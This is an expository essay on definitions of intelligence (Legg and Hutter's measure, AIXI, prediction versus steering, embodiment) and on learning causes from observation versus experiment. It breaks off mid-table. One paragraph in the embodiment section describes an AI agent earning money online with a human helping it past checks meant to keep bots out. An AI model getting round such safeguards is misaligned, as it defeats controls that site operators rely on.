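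Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in it. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight, as in Solomonoff's method of prediction. No computer can calculate K exactly, so the formula defines intelligence but does not yet provide a test for it.

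Suppose there were only two environments. One takes 2 bits to describe and has a single button, which pays. The other takes 3 bits and has a second button that pays better, but an agent can discover this only by pressing it. The weights are 1/4 and 1/8. An agent that never explores earns 0.9 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second, while an agent that explores earns 0.9 and 0.8. Their totals are

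never explores: 0.9/4 + 0.5/8 = 0.2875,

explores: 0.9/4 + 0.8/8 = 0.325.

The explorer scores higher because exploring led it to more reward. What it learned does not itself add to its score. If the second button had given less reward, pressing it would have lowered the explorer's score in that environment, no matter how much the explorer learned by doing so.

The timing of rewards matters too. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 on every turn with one that experiments for 80 turns, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns their totals are about 90 and 36. The experimenter catches up at turn 640 and leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000 turns. But if each turn counts for 5 per cent less than the one before, the experimenter never catches up. The turns left after it finishes experimenting carry less than 2 per cent of the total weight,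 so its weighted average is about 0.21, against 0.9 for the other agent. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a discount rate by letting each environment determine the timing of its rewards, which can total at most 1.

The measure also covers systems that only predict, because a prediction counts as an action. In Legg and Hutter's example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a player who keeps count can find this out and change the guess. Ledger could play this game if somebody entered its most probable answer as its guess.

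Prediction is therefore one part of what the formula measures, and Legg and Hutter think a test of prediction alone leaves out too much. They criticise the C-Test, a set of sequence-completion puzzles, for using only passive environments, in which the subject's answers change nothing. They say of another test with the same limitation, as Dewey might have, that success in the real world takes more than "an insightful spectator".

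They do accept that an agent might be intelligent in an abstract sense without having any objective, but they set this possibility aside because such intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. That may be true of the Weather Watchers, the imaginary creatures that think but cannot act, but not of Ledger, since anyone can compare its probabilities with what happens, and chemists would find them useful.

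### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in or, in Legg and Hutter's terms, on the "reference machine" that runs it. We can see why this matters by adding to the toy example a third environment, in which pressing the second button ends the game almost at once. An agent that never explores earns 0.9 there, and one that explores earns 0.1. Suppose the game-ending button takes 6 bits to describe in one language and 3 in another, while the higher-reward button takes 3 bits in the first and 6 in the second.

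| Environment | Never explores | Explores | Weight, first language | Weight, second language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single button | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Better second button | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| Deadly second button | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1/64 | 1/8 |
| **Total, first language** | 0.302 | 0.327 | | |
| **Total, second language** | 0.345 | 0.250 | | |

The explorer is the more intelligent agent in the first language and the less intelligent one in the second, although neither agent has changed.

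Legg and Hutter knew about this problem but expected it to be minor for highly intelligent machines, provided that the reference machine was simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that for any rule of action a computer can follow, including "do nothing", some reference machine gives it a score as close to the maximum as one likes. They also showed that a reference machine can give a score close to the minimum to AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine. They find out which action AIXI takes first, then choose a machine that puts nearly all the weight on an environment where this action leads to zero reward forever and any other action leads to full reward forever.

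Solomonoff's predictor also depends on the language, but it recovers from mistaken initial assumptions because data that count against them keep arriving whatever it predicts. An agent, however, can start with an assumption that stops it from collecting the data that would correct it. Leike and Hutter give AIXI a strong initial belief that any departure from a certain routine leads to zero reward forever. As long as AIXI expects a little reward from the routine, it follows the routine and never finds out that the belief is false. It learns to predict the results only of the actions it takes.

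So even an agent with the highest possible score might never run an experiment. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes the definition will imply experimenting. Leike and Hutter mention adding a component that makes the agent explore, but the agent then explores too much, taking actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely costly or dangerous.

A defender can fairly say that these reference machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural. But nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which machines are natural. One could require that a machine's programs have short translations into those of some standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard.

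*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects to averaging over all environments, since people care about the one they live in. It argues that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, although Google's driving system would do worse than AIXI at everything unrelated to driving. Legg and Hutter's answer is that dealing with a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience, whereas intelligence is the ability to learn quickly. This seems right, but it means that a high score on their measure would be little help in choosing a system to run a particular laboratory.

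### Prediction and steering

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* defines intelligence by the work it does, much as an engine can be defined as anything that turns other forms of energy into motion. Yudkowsky and Soares divide this work into prediction and steering, where steering means choosing actions to bring about a preferred state of the world. Systems that have little in common with a brain can do some of this work. The stock market does some predicting, since today's share prices are a good guide to tomorrow's, and the chess program Stockfish steers games towards checkmate.

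Steering, unlike prediction, involves a free choice of goal. Suppose two systems accept Ledger's figures, 60 per cent for nickel and 40 per cent for copper. One works for a manufacturer who wants the reaction to go fast, so it orders nickel. The other works for a safety officer who wants a mixture that won't react, so it orders copper. Each has a 60 per cent chance of achieving its goal. If new data raise the figure for nickel to 93 per cent, both will accept it and keep ordering different salts, with more confidence than before.

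Yudkowsky and Soares support the distinction with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, it says that anything that pursues some outcomes over others is either inefficient or behaves as if it had a set of probabilities and a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Such an agent chooses the action with the highest value of

Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome).

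Observations can show that the probabilities P are wrong, but not that the utilities U are, because the theorem allows an agent to value outcomes in any consistent way.

Prediction and steering can still interfere with each other in a real mind. In Aesop's fable, a fox fails to reach some grapes and decides that they were probably sour. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the fox has let a failure of steering change its prediction. If a rabbit later offered to fetch the grapes for very little in return and the fox refused, the fox would miss out on food it had wanted. They also think that prediction in real systems needs steering, so they doubt that anyone could build a superintelligence that only predicts.

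Assessing prediction and steering separately avoids a weakness of single scores such as Chen's, which combine accuracy with benefit and so can hide differences between the two abilities. A separate assessment can show that Ledger predicts very well but hardly steers at all. However, judging how well a system steers requires knowing its goal.

Legg and Hutter get round this problem by giving every agent the same goal, which is reward. An agent that pursues something else then scores badly, however skilled it is. Leike and Hutter describe an extreme case, AIXI's "twin sister", which tries to collect as little reward as possible. It gets the lowest score, below an agent that acts at random, yet they note that scoring very low is just as hard as scoring very high. The twin needs all the knowledge of its surroundings that AIXI has. The formula's score therefore depends on an agent's goal as well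 as its ability.

A better version of the definition would measure how well a system reaches whatever goal it has. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that steering involves skills that apply whatever the goal, since an instructor can teach people to drive without knowing where they will want to go. To use this definition, an examiner would have to find out the system's goal, which may be hard if the system is unfamiliar or has a reason to hide it.

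### Bodies and surroundings

These definitions treat thinking and acting as separate. Embodied and enactive theorists make the stronger claim that acting is part of cognition. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks described robots that ran several simple behaviours at once. One kept the robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. These behaviours connected sensors to motors without a central model of the world, so the robot used its sensors when it needed to locate something like a chair.

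Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch published *The Embodied Mind* in the same year. They argued that what an animal perceives depends on what it does, so its mind does not picture a world that is already there. They cited an experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, who raised kittens in the dark and let them see only under controlled conditions. Some kittens walked about and pulled others in small carriages, so both groups saw much the same things. When the researchers released them after a few weeks, the kittens that had walked behaved normally, but those that had ridden bumped into objects and fell over edges.

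The experiment shows that kittens need to move to learn to guide their movements by sight. It doesn't show that the passenger kittens failed to understand what they saw, since bumping and falling are failures of action. Patients with locked-in syndrome are hard to reconcile with the stronger claim, because they still think even though they can barely move. An embodied theorist can reply that these patients moved normally for years before their injuries. But that reply makes action something a mind needs while it develops, rather than part of thinking. It would also allow Ledger to be intelligent, provided that it can learn from the records of people who did move.

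Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, take an intermediate position. Grounding means that symbols get their meaning from a consistent connection with something outside the symbols. A body provides this connection, as when a child learns "hot" partly by touching things, but they argue that a digital environment can provide it too. They collect five definitions of intelligence, including Wechsler's and Legg and Hutter's, and extract four properties that together would satisfy all five: motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They argue that a system without a body could have all four.

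They don't think prediction needs grounding, since language models predict text very well from its statistics. They think the other three do need it. A system that only knows which symbols tend to follow which has no reason to prefer one state of affairs to another, and they say it can't learn what causes what without acting and seeing what changes.

One example is a language model that has files for memory, can write its own tools, and must earn a certain sum online by a deadline. It might sell code fixes or a small program, compare the average return on each, and drop whatever pays badly, which amounts to running experiments without a laboratory. The system relies on a cooperative human to transfer money and get it past checks designed to keep bots out, but all the ideas have to come from the system.

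The argument that intelligence doesn't need a body is fairly strong. If the four properties are enough and a digital system could have them, a body isn't necessary. The argument that intelligence needs grounding is weaker. Ma and Narayanan show at most that the four properties are *sufficient* for intelligence, not that each is necessary. They add that prediction alone satisfies none of the five definitions. But all five come from people who already thought of intelligence as more than prediction, so someone who agrees with Hawkins that prediction is enough has no reason to accept the list.

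In *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026) also require more than prediction, but they deny that acting is enough. They define agency as the capacity to act on predictions. They say an intelligent system must also learn from its interactions, monitor how well that learning is working, and change what it observes or does when the learning stops working. To monitor how well the learning is working, they propose a quantity P, which is the information that a system's state and action share with the next state, divided by the total information in all three.

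To test the idea, they disturbed simulated running robots in 168 trials, for example by changing gravity or adding noise to what the robots sensed. A monitor based on P and related quantities detected about 89 per cent of the disturbances, while monitoring the robots' rewards detected about 44 per cent. This is a reason to monitor more than rewards while a machine is operating, but it is less relevant to what intelligence is. Hafez and colleagues conclude that current AI systems have agency but not intelligence, mainly because their definition of intelligence requires self-monitoring. Their account of agency is also odd, because it requires that a system's information not fully determine its actions. A system that always took the best action it could find, without ever choosing at random, would not count as an agent.

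### A machine that looks everything up

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) contains the best-known objection to judging intelligence by performance. Block imagines programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour and store them all in a machine. Each time a judge types a remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. The machine would pass Turing's test, but it only looks up replies, and Block said it had the intelligence of a toaster.

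Nobody could build Block's machine. If a judge could make a thousand different remarks at each turn, the machine's table would need more entries after 17 turns than the Earth has atoms. But Block's point is about what intelligence means, so the machine only has to be logically possible.

Legg and Hutter's measure has the same problem. Leike and Hutter show that a table listing AIXI's actions for a limited number of turns can score almost as well as AIXI, because later rewards count for so little. For example, if each turn counts for 5 per cent less than the one before, the first 90 turns carry 99 per cent of the weight. A table that covers them needs about 10^27 entries, even if the agent can receive only two signals on each turn. After those 90 turns, the machine can repeat one action forever and lose at most a hundredth of a point.

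Legg and Hutter do not care how an agent works inside. If it succeeds in a huge range of environments, they consider it a powerful and flexible machine, whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large lookup table. This is a good approach for someone deciding whether a machine can do a job. It is less useful to someone who wants the word "intelligent" to explain why the machine succeeds, because a machine that uses a table succeeds because somebody else worked out all the answers beforehand.

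The objection also applies to a definition based on prediction, because a table could contain the correct probability for every question that anyone will ask. Ledger might be such a table. Either definition can add a condition about what happens inside the system. Legg and Hutter mention Dowe's suggestion that a candidate in Turing's test should also have a compressed representation of its subject, which a table of answers lacks. *Disentangling Competence and Intelligence* similarly puts a direct link from observation to action at the lowest of its three levels of cognition.

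A table could also make a system look like an experimenter. Suppose that Bench, the imaginary system with a laboratory robot, ran the reaction with nickel alone because its table listed that action, not to learn which salt drives the reaction. The robot would pour the same salt and record the same result either way, so an onlooker who saw only the flask could not tell whether Bench was investigating anything.

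### Better tools

The other common objection is that an action-based definition counts better tools as greater intelligence. *Disentangling Competence and Intelligence* raises this objection to Legg and Hutter's informal definition, using the example of an agent that loses its legs.

This objection can be answered using the formal version, in which an agent is only a rule that turns a history into the next action, and the environment determines what each action does. Legs therefore belong to the environment. When the agent loses them, it moves from an environment where "step forward" changes its position to one where the same signal does nothing. Its score doesn't change, because the sum already includes both environments. Giving Bench ten extra robots wouldn't change its score either. Legg and Hutter quote a definition by the computer scientist John McCarthy that includes the same idea,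 describing intelligence as "the computational part" of the ability to achieve goals in the world.

This works for legs and robots but less well for tools that help with thinking. A notebook, a calculator or a search engine could count as part of the agent or part of its surroundings, and an AI system's score on a test can depend on the software it uses to take the test. Legg and Hutter do not require a system to use its computing power efficiently. They say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain. By the same reasoning, a system that needs an enormous computer to match a person is no less intelligent than the person. That makes it difficult to say why a processor inside the machine should count towards its intelligence when a calculator on the desk does not.

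In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects depend on power, the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. People today have much the same brains as people in the distant past, but they can do far more because of their knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that comparing machines with unaided human brains is misleading, since people will also have AI among their tools. An AI system's power also depends on what people allow it to do.

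This correction is useful to someone deciding how much access to give Bench. People provide the robot, the budget and the permission to use them, and can withhold them from a very intelligent system or give them to a stupid one. But the word "power" can't replace "intelligence" in every use. If two systems had the same access to the laboratory, with the same robot and budget, one might pour the nickel alone while the other kept pouring from the premixed bottle, and the chemists would still need a word for what the second one lacked.

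## Can a system learn what causes what without experiments of its own?

The chemists in the imaginary laboratory always poured nickel and copper from one premixed bottle, so Ledger could not learn from their records which salt drives the reaction. More varied records would help but might still not be enough, because even unlimited records of what happened may not show what would happen if someone intervened.

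The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions of this kind into three levels. Questions of association are about what seeing one thing suggests about another, such as what a symptom suggests about a disease. Questions of intervention are about what would happen if someone set a variable from outside, an action Pearl writes as do(X = x). An example is whether a headache would go away if the patient took an aspirin. Counterfactual questions are about how a past case would have gone if something had been different, such as whether the headache would have gone away without the aspirin.

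*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) uses an invented drug to show how much the answers can differ. A quarter of the patients are naturally resistant to the disease. The drug helps these patients and harms everyone else. Nearly all the resistant patients have high blood pressure, nobody else does, and doctors usually give the drug to patients with high blood pressure. The drug therefore goes mainly to people who would probably have survived anyway.

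| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | How many survive among those who took the drug, and among those who did not? | 74% and 32% |
| Intervention | How many would survive if everyone took it, and if nobody did? | 25% and 40% |
| Counterfactual | Of those who went without it and died, how many would it have saved? | About 2% |

Someone who looked only at the records would think the drug more than doubles a patient's chances, yet giving it to everyone would kill people. A randomised trial, in which a coin toss decides who gets the drug, would reveal the harm. No trial could answer the counterfactual question, because nobody can go back and treat patients who have died. Answering it requires knowing how the drug works in each kind of patient.

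Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this gap between the levels is normal. Their causal hierarchy theorem shows that for almost every causal model, there is another that matches it on everything at the lower level but differs on something higher up. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. Between association and intervention, there are no exceptions. Every model has a rival that produces exactly the same statistics but implies different effects of interventions, so neither more observational data nor a faster computer can tell the two apart.

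The theorem also applies when the records show no connection. In another of their examples, half of the patients who take a treatment recover, and so do half of those who don't. The records would be the same whether the treatment did nothing or worked for a quarter of all patients, none of whom ever take it. In the second case, treating everyone would raise recoveries from 50 to 75 per cent.

### Three explanations for one set of records

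A smaller example makes it possible to follow the arithmetic. Suppose an old machine has two switches, X and Y, that flip by themselves. Each is on half the time, and an engineer's records show them in the same position 80 per cent of the time. Three explanations fit:

- X drives Y. X is on half the time, and Y copies it 80 per cent of the time.
- Y drives X, in the same way.
- A hidden timer drives both, and each switch copies the timer about 89 per cent of the time. The switches then agree when both copy it (probability 0.787) or both fail to (0.013), which adds up to 0.80.

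Under all three explanations, both switches are on with probability 0.4, both are off with probability 0.4, and each of the two mismatches has probability 0.1, so any given line in the records is as likely under one explanation as under another. If the engineer thought the three explanations equally likely before reading the records, they will still be equally likely after a million lines.

The explanations come apart when the engineer holds a switch in place.

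| Explanation | How often the switches agree | Chance Y is on when the engineer holds X on | Chance X is on when the engineer holds Y on |
|---|---|---|---|
| X drives Y | 80% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Y drives X | 80% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| A timer drives both | 80% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Holding X on cuts it off from whatever normally moves it. If Y or a timer normally moves X, then Y carries on as before and is on half the time. Suppose the engineer holds X on in 20 separate trials and finds Y on in 16 of them. The probability of that result if X drives Y, divided by its probability on either of the other explanations, is

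(0.8^16 × 0.2^4) / 0.5^20 ≈ 47.

So 20 trials make "X drives Y" about 47 times as likely as each alternative, raising its probability from one third to about 96 per cent.

If Y had been on in only 10 of the 20 trials, the odds would have been about 87 to 1 against "X drives Y". But "Y drives X" and the timer would still be tied, since Y had an even chance of being on under both. To tell them apart, the engineer would have to hold Y on and look at X. If X were on in 16 of 20 trials, the result would favour "Y drives X" over the timer by the same 47 to 1.

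In a real machine, X might drive Y weakly while a timer also moves both. Holding X on would then give a figure between 0.5 and 0.8, and the engineer would need more trials of the same kind to tell what was happening.

### How many experiments are enough?

Most systems have more than two variables, but the number of experiments needed grows slowly as variables are added. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) gives the number needed to find every direct causal link among N variables. An experiment here means setting one or more of the variables at random and seeing which of the others change with them.

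If each experiment can randomise only one of N variables, N − 1 experiments are enough. If each can randomise any number at once, log₂ N + 1 are enough, rounded down to a whole number. In the worst case, no plan can succeed with fewer. For eight variables, that means seven experiments when randomising one at a time or four when randomising any number, and for a thousand variables, 999 or ten.

Fewer experiments are needed because each one can test many pairs at once. If we randomise only one variable of a pair, we can see whether it affects the other, but if we randomise both, we learn nothing about the pair because randomisation overrides any influence between them. With eight variables, A to H, we can randomise A, B, C and D in one experiment, A, B, E and F in the next, and A, C, E and G in a third. For any two variables, at least one of these experiments randomises only one of them. But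 A is randomised every time, so we can't learn from these three experiments whether anything affects A. A fourth round, in which the experimenters only observe, shows which variables are directly connected to A. If a variable is directly connected to A and A doesn't affect it, that variable must affect A.

These numbers rest on strong assumptions. Eberhardt and colleagues assume that there are no hidden common causes, that the sample was not selected in a biased way, and that no variable affects itself through a loop. The timer is a hidden common cause, so it breaks the first assumption. They also assume that every experiment yields enough data to be certain which variables are related, whereas real experiments need many trials, as those on the switches did. When there may be hidden causes, they conjecture that N experiments on single variables always suffice, or 2 log₂ N if each experiment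 can randomise many variables at once. For the two switches this gives two experiments, one holding X and one holding Y, which is what the engineer needed.

The count also leaves out cost and permission. Biologists can suppress several genes in a cell at once, but nobody can randomly assign recessions to countries. For variables like recessions, people have to learn about causes some other way.

### Getting causes out of observation

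Bareinboim and colleagues prove that observation alone is not enough to learn about causes. They do not take their theorem to rule out learning about causes from observation combined with assumptions, which is what much of their field studies.

Sometimes the assumption can be quite general. Suppose the engineer's records include a third switch, Z, which is related to Y but not to X. X and Z would be related if Y drove both of them, or if one of them drove Y and Y drove the other. That leaves only the possibility that X and Z both drive Y. The engineer has found the direction of a cause without touching the machine, but only by assuming that no hidden timer is at work and that no two influences cancel out exactly.

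Another way to learn causes without running experiments is to use a natural experiment, in which events separate the possible causes without anyone intending to test them. If the laboratory's supplier ran out of copper for a week, the chemists would have to use nickel alone, and Ledger could use that week's records to tell nickel's effect from copper's, which it could not do with the other records. In London in the 1850s, the physician John Snow compared households in the same streets that got their water from different companies. Cholera killed far more people in the houses whose company drew its water from a stretch of the Thames polluted by sewage. A natural experiment is reliable only if the event that separated the causes did not affect the outcome in some other way. The week without copper would mislead Ledger if the shortage also made the chemists switch to a cheaper solvent.

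Astronomy is the usual example of a science that manages without interventions, since nobody can move a planet to see what happens. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the motion of Uranus to work out where an undiscovered planet had to be, and Johann Galle found Neptune close to that spot. This was knowledge of causes in a strong sense, because the law of gravity Le Verrier relied on also lets us calculate what would happen if a planet were heavier or in a different place.

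Astronomers had big advantages, though. A few large bodies dominate the solar system, and little else could act as a hidden cause. People had also studied gravity on Earth by dropping weights and swinging pendulums, and Newton connected the Moon's motion with that of falling objects. So astronomers rely on a theory that other people's experiments helped to support, even though they do not intervene on planets themselves.

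In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a model on orbits without this help. They wanted to know whether a foundation model (a large model trained on a lot of data for use in many tasks) had learned the laws behind its data. To test this, they gave the trained model a small amount of new information and looked at how it extrapolated. A model that had learned Newton's laws should extrapolate according to them, for example when the new task is to state the force on a planet.

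The model predicted the paths of planets very accurately, but it showed no tendency towards Newtonian mechanics when it extrapolated. When the researchers fitted a formula to its predictions of force, the resulting law was nonsensical. A system can evidently predict where a planet will go without correctly identifying what moves it. The researchers also found that models which do better on such tests are better at learning new tasks that depend on the underlying laws.

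That result suggests that accuracy on familiar questions is a poor measure of understanding, but it is weak evidence that a system has to experiment. Newton's law fit the orbits the model saw, and a learner with a stronger preference for simple laws might have found it. In the case of the two switches, however, no learner could find the right explanation from the records, because they don't support it over the alternatives. The orbit model failed at least partly because of how it used its data, and more thinking or a better training method might fix that.

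### Reading about other people's experiments

An AI system that runs no experiments can still learn from interventions, mainly because people write down the ones they perform. A laboratory notebook that reads "added nickel alone, no reaction" records an intervention, whether a person or a machine reads it. Readers of a scientific paper likewise get the results of interventions they did not perform. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) states, "Passive data is not necessarily strictly observational."

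Pearl argued that a machine that learns only by fitting data can't get beyond association, however sophisticated its method, because it uses nothing outside the data. That is right for records of two switches flipping by themselves, but it doesn't follow for text from the internet, which is full of people describing what they changed, what happened and why.

Lampinen and colleagues also asked whether a system could learn *how to experiment* from such material, as a student might learn to be a scientist from a textbook. They simulated systems of five variables, with new causal links each time. A programmed expert first set each variable in turn and observed the effects, then used what it had found to make an assigned variable as large as possible. During training, the learner never acted on the systems itself and only learned to predict what the expert would do next.

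During training, D never affected E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the learner act in systems where the strongest influence on E ran through D. It tried each variable, discovered the new link and used it, earning close to the highest possible reward. If it had only memorised which variables mattered in training, it would have ignored D. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had worked best so far or following correlations. A learner that could only watch at this stage did worse.

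In a version with ten variables, a cue showed which five were relevant. The learner tested only those five, once each, even when it had never seen the expert test that set, which is a modest form of experimental design.

In another task, objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and the learner earned a reward for picking up the object that was unique in one of these features, but it wasn't told which feature counted. It had a "magic wand" for changing one feature of an object, so it could give an object a unique shape, pick it up and see whether shape was what counted. It learned to experiment this way much more readily when it also had to predict short explanations of each result.

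The researchers also tried training data in which the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the examples alone could not show which feature earned the reward. Learners that had to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose by shape, and those given explanations about texture chose by texture. But a false explanation would presumably have influenced the learners just as much, so a system that learns this way depends on the people who write the explanations to get them right.

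Finally, they gave a text version of the odd-one-out task to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. After four worked examples in which colour or shape mattered, it could carry out the right tests and draw the right conclusion when texture mattered instead. It could also do this when colour or shape was the feature left out of the examples. It succeeded only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

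These were small systems with few possible experiments and no feedback loops, and the researchers did not claim that watching is as good as doing. Their language model is also old. Developers now commonly train models further by rewarding the results of their actions, so a newer model's skill at experimenting is weak evidence of what reading alone can teach. The 2023 result remains useful because its learners were purely passive, and it shows that a system can learn the *method* of experimenting from other people's experiments. The learners still had to find out for themselves about the particular system in front of them, which nobody had described to them.

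### What a system that adapts must know

Two papers by researchers at Google DeepMind examine what a system must have learned if it copes well when its surroundings change. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt prove that any agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of whatever produces its data. These changes are interventions, such as moving an object in a picture or fixing the value of a variable. Richens and Everitt measure how well the agent copes by its regret, which is how far its expected score falls short of the best possible.

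A bet on the two switches shows why this should be true. Suppose an agent must guess whether Y is on, without seeing either switch, and wins a point if it is right. An examiner tells it that, with probability *p*, someone has held X on, and otherwise they have held Y off. If X drives Y, then Y is on with probability 0.8*p*. The best guess is "off" when *p* is below 0.625 and "on" when it is above, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. If X doesn't affect Y, then Y is on with probability 0.5*p*, and "on" is never the better guess.

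An examiner who sees the agent change its guess at *p* = 0.625 can work out that holding X on turns Y on 80 per cent of the time. The agent must have that fact in some form to make the best guess at every value of *p*. Richens and Everitt's proof generalises this method. Their algorithm collects the agent's decisions under many mixtures of changes, finds the points where the decisions flip, and uses them to reconstruct a causal model covering every variable that affects the agent's score. If the agent is slightly worse than perfect, the reconstructed model is slightly wrong and may leave out weak links. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough for an agent to adapt well.

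The theorem requires good decisions under all mixtures of a wide class of interventions, which is more than anyone expects of a real system. It also applies only when the agent's decision does not alter the part of the world that its score depends on, which is true of a bet or a medical diagnosis but not of driving a car. *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), extends the result to agents whose decisions do have such effects. *General agents contain world models* (2025) makes a related claim about agents that can reach many kinds of goal.

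These results support the action-based view of intelligence less than the word "agents" might suggest, because Richens and Everitt count a prediction as a decision. Their theorem therefore applies to Ledger too. If Ledger gave the right probabilities for what would happen under every change to the laboratory, it would have to know what causes what. The theorem is a reason to think that good prediction in changing circumstances requires causal knowledge. It doesn't specify how a system must store this knowledge, so a big enough lookup table would satisfy it, though few people would call such a table a model.

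The theorem also doesn't show where the causal knowledge comes from. Observation alone can't supply it, so a system that adapts this well must have had something more, which could be its own experiments, other people's, or correct assumptions that its designers built in.

### Does it matter who runs the experiment?

A system can need data from interventions without having to intervene itself. The best-known experiment in support of learning by doing does not distinguish between these two needs.

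In Held and Hein's experiment with pairs of kittens, one of each pair walked round a carousel for about three hours a day while the other rode in a carriage. The researchers then put each kitten on a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a patterned surface just under one side and a deep drop under the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the deep side, while the kittens that had ridden showed no sign of telling the sides apart.

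The carousel gave both kittens the same sights, but only the walker could connect each step it took with the change in view that followed. The passenger saw the view change without any record of the steps that caused it, like someone in the switch example who sees Y but doesn't know when somebody held X on. Someone reading a laboratory notebook has more information than the passenger did, because the notebook records both the intervention and its result. We therefore can't tell whether the passenger failed because it did not act or because it lacked half the record.

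Later researchers also doubted that walking made the difference. In 1988, Walk and colleagues suggested that the passengers had paid less attention because nothing they saw mattered to them. They repeated the experiment with kittens that couldn't walk but had toy cars to watch, and with others that could drive a small cart by lifting their heads. Both groups learned to avoid the drop. The kittens watching the cars had no control over their own movement, so it seems kittens can learn to see depth without moving themselves around.

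Held's side had some evidence in reply. In a follow-up with Hein and others in 1970, kittens walked while using one eye and rode while using the other. They later avoided the cliff when using the walking eye but not when using the riding eye. This rules out the idea that riding makes a kitten timid or slow in general, but not Walk's explanation, because a kitten might pay less attention whenever it rides. Held also found that people wearing prisms that shifted their view sideways adjusted if they walked about, but not if someone pushed them in a wheelchair. Other laboratories often failed to repeat this, and some found that people could adjust without moving at all. By the late 1970s most researchers in the field thought that moving oneself helps but is not essential.

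The modern case for learning by doing is about AI. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton predict that new AI agents will reach superhuman abilities by learning mainly from their own experience, whereas earlier systems learned from human writing. They argue that progress from human data alone is slowing, according to TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025). In a talk that June, reported in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), Sutton showed a video of a baby crawling and examining its toys. He said the baby was producing new knowledge through experience, which language models trained on human text could not do.

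Part of this argument is that human records contain only what humans have tried, so a system needs new data to go beyond them. That seems right, but the data could come from anyone. When Compass names the nickel test and a chemist runs it, the result is as new as if Bench had run it. The baby is in the same position as Lampinen's learners, because nobody has described its toys to it. If a parent squeezed each toy and reported what happened, the baby would miss less knowledge than Sutton's contrast suggests.

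A better argument for acting oneself is that a learner's own mistakes put it in situations that other people's records don't cover. Someone who learned to drive only by watching experts might never see how to recover from a skid, because experts rarely skid. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and expect systems that also train by acting to end up with more reliable strategies than purely passive ones. Other people's records also leave out facts about the learner's own equipment. If the gripper on Bench's robot sticks slightly, no textbook will mention it, so somebody has to test that particular gripper. Here too, a technician could run the tests and write down the results, but it would be slow. A system that acts for itself can choose each test based on the last result, thousands of times a day.

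Acting can also mislead a system about what causes what. The doctors in Bareinboim and colleagues' example chose which patients got the drug, gave it and watched what happened. But because they chose by blood pressure, their experience was no better than observation as a guide to the drug's average effect, and it led them to the wrong conclusion. An intervention in Pearl's sense has to set the variable independently of whatever else affects the outcome, which is why trials assign treatment at random. A system that learned from years of its own well-chosen actions could be as wrong about the drug as those doctors, while Ledger, which has never treated anybody, could get it right by reading the report of one randomised trial.

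## When would an intelligent system choose to run an experiment?

A system can know which test would settle a question and still have no reason to run it. Whether it has one depends on what its designers built it to do. Systems with the same beliefs can treat the same test differently if one seeks reward, another seeks knowledge, a third works by active inference (a theory from neuroscience) and a fourth only predicts.

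Suppose the engineer with the two switches has ruled out every explanation except two, that X drives Y and that a hidden timer drives both, and thinks these are equally likely. If the engineer holds X on, Y will be on with probability 0.8 under the first explanation and 0.5 under the second.

### What a test is worth to a reward seeker

A contractor offers to rebuild the machine so that it controls Y through X. The job will earn the engineer $10 if X drives Y and lose $8 if it doesn't, and declining earns nothing. Without a test, accepting is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = $1 on average, so the engineer should accept. An engineer who knew in advance whether X drives Y would accept only if it does, and would earn 0.5 × 10 = $5 on average. No test can be worth more than the difference, $4.

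A single trial, in which the engineer holds X on and looks at Y, still leaves the engineer far from certain. The table shows how much each of the two possible results contributes to the expected payoff of each choice.

| Choice | Part from "Y on" | Part from "Y off" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0.40 × 10 − 0.25 × 8 = 2 | 0.10 × 10 − 0.25 × 8 = −1 | $1 |
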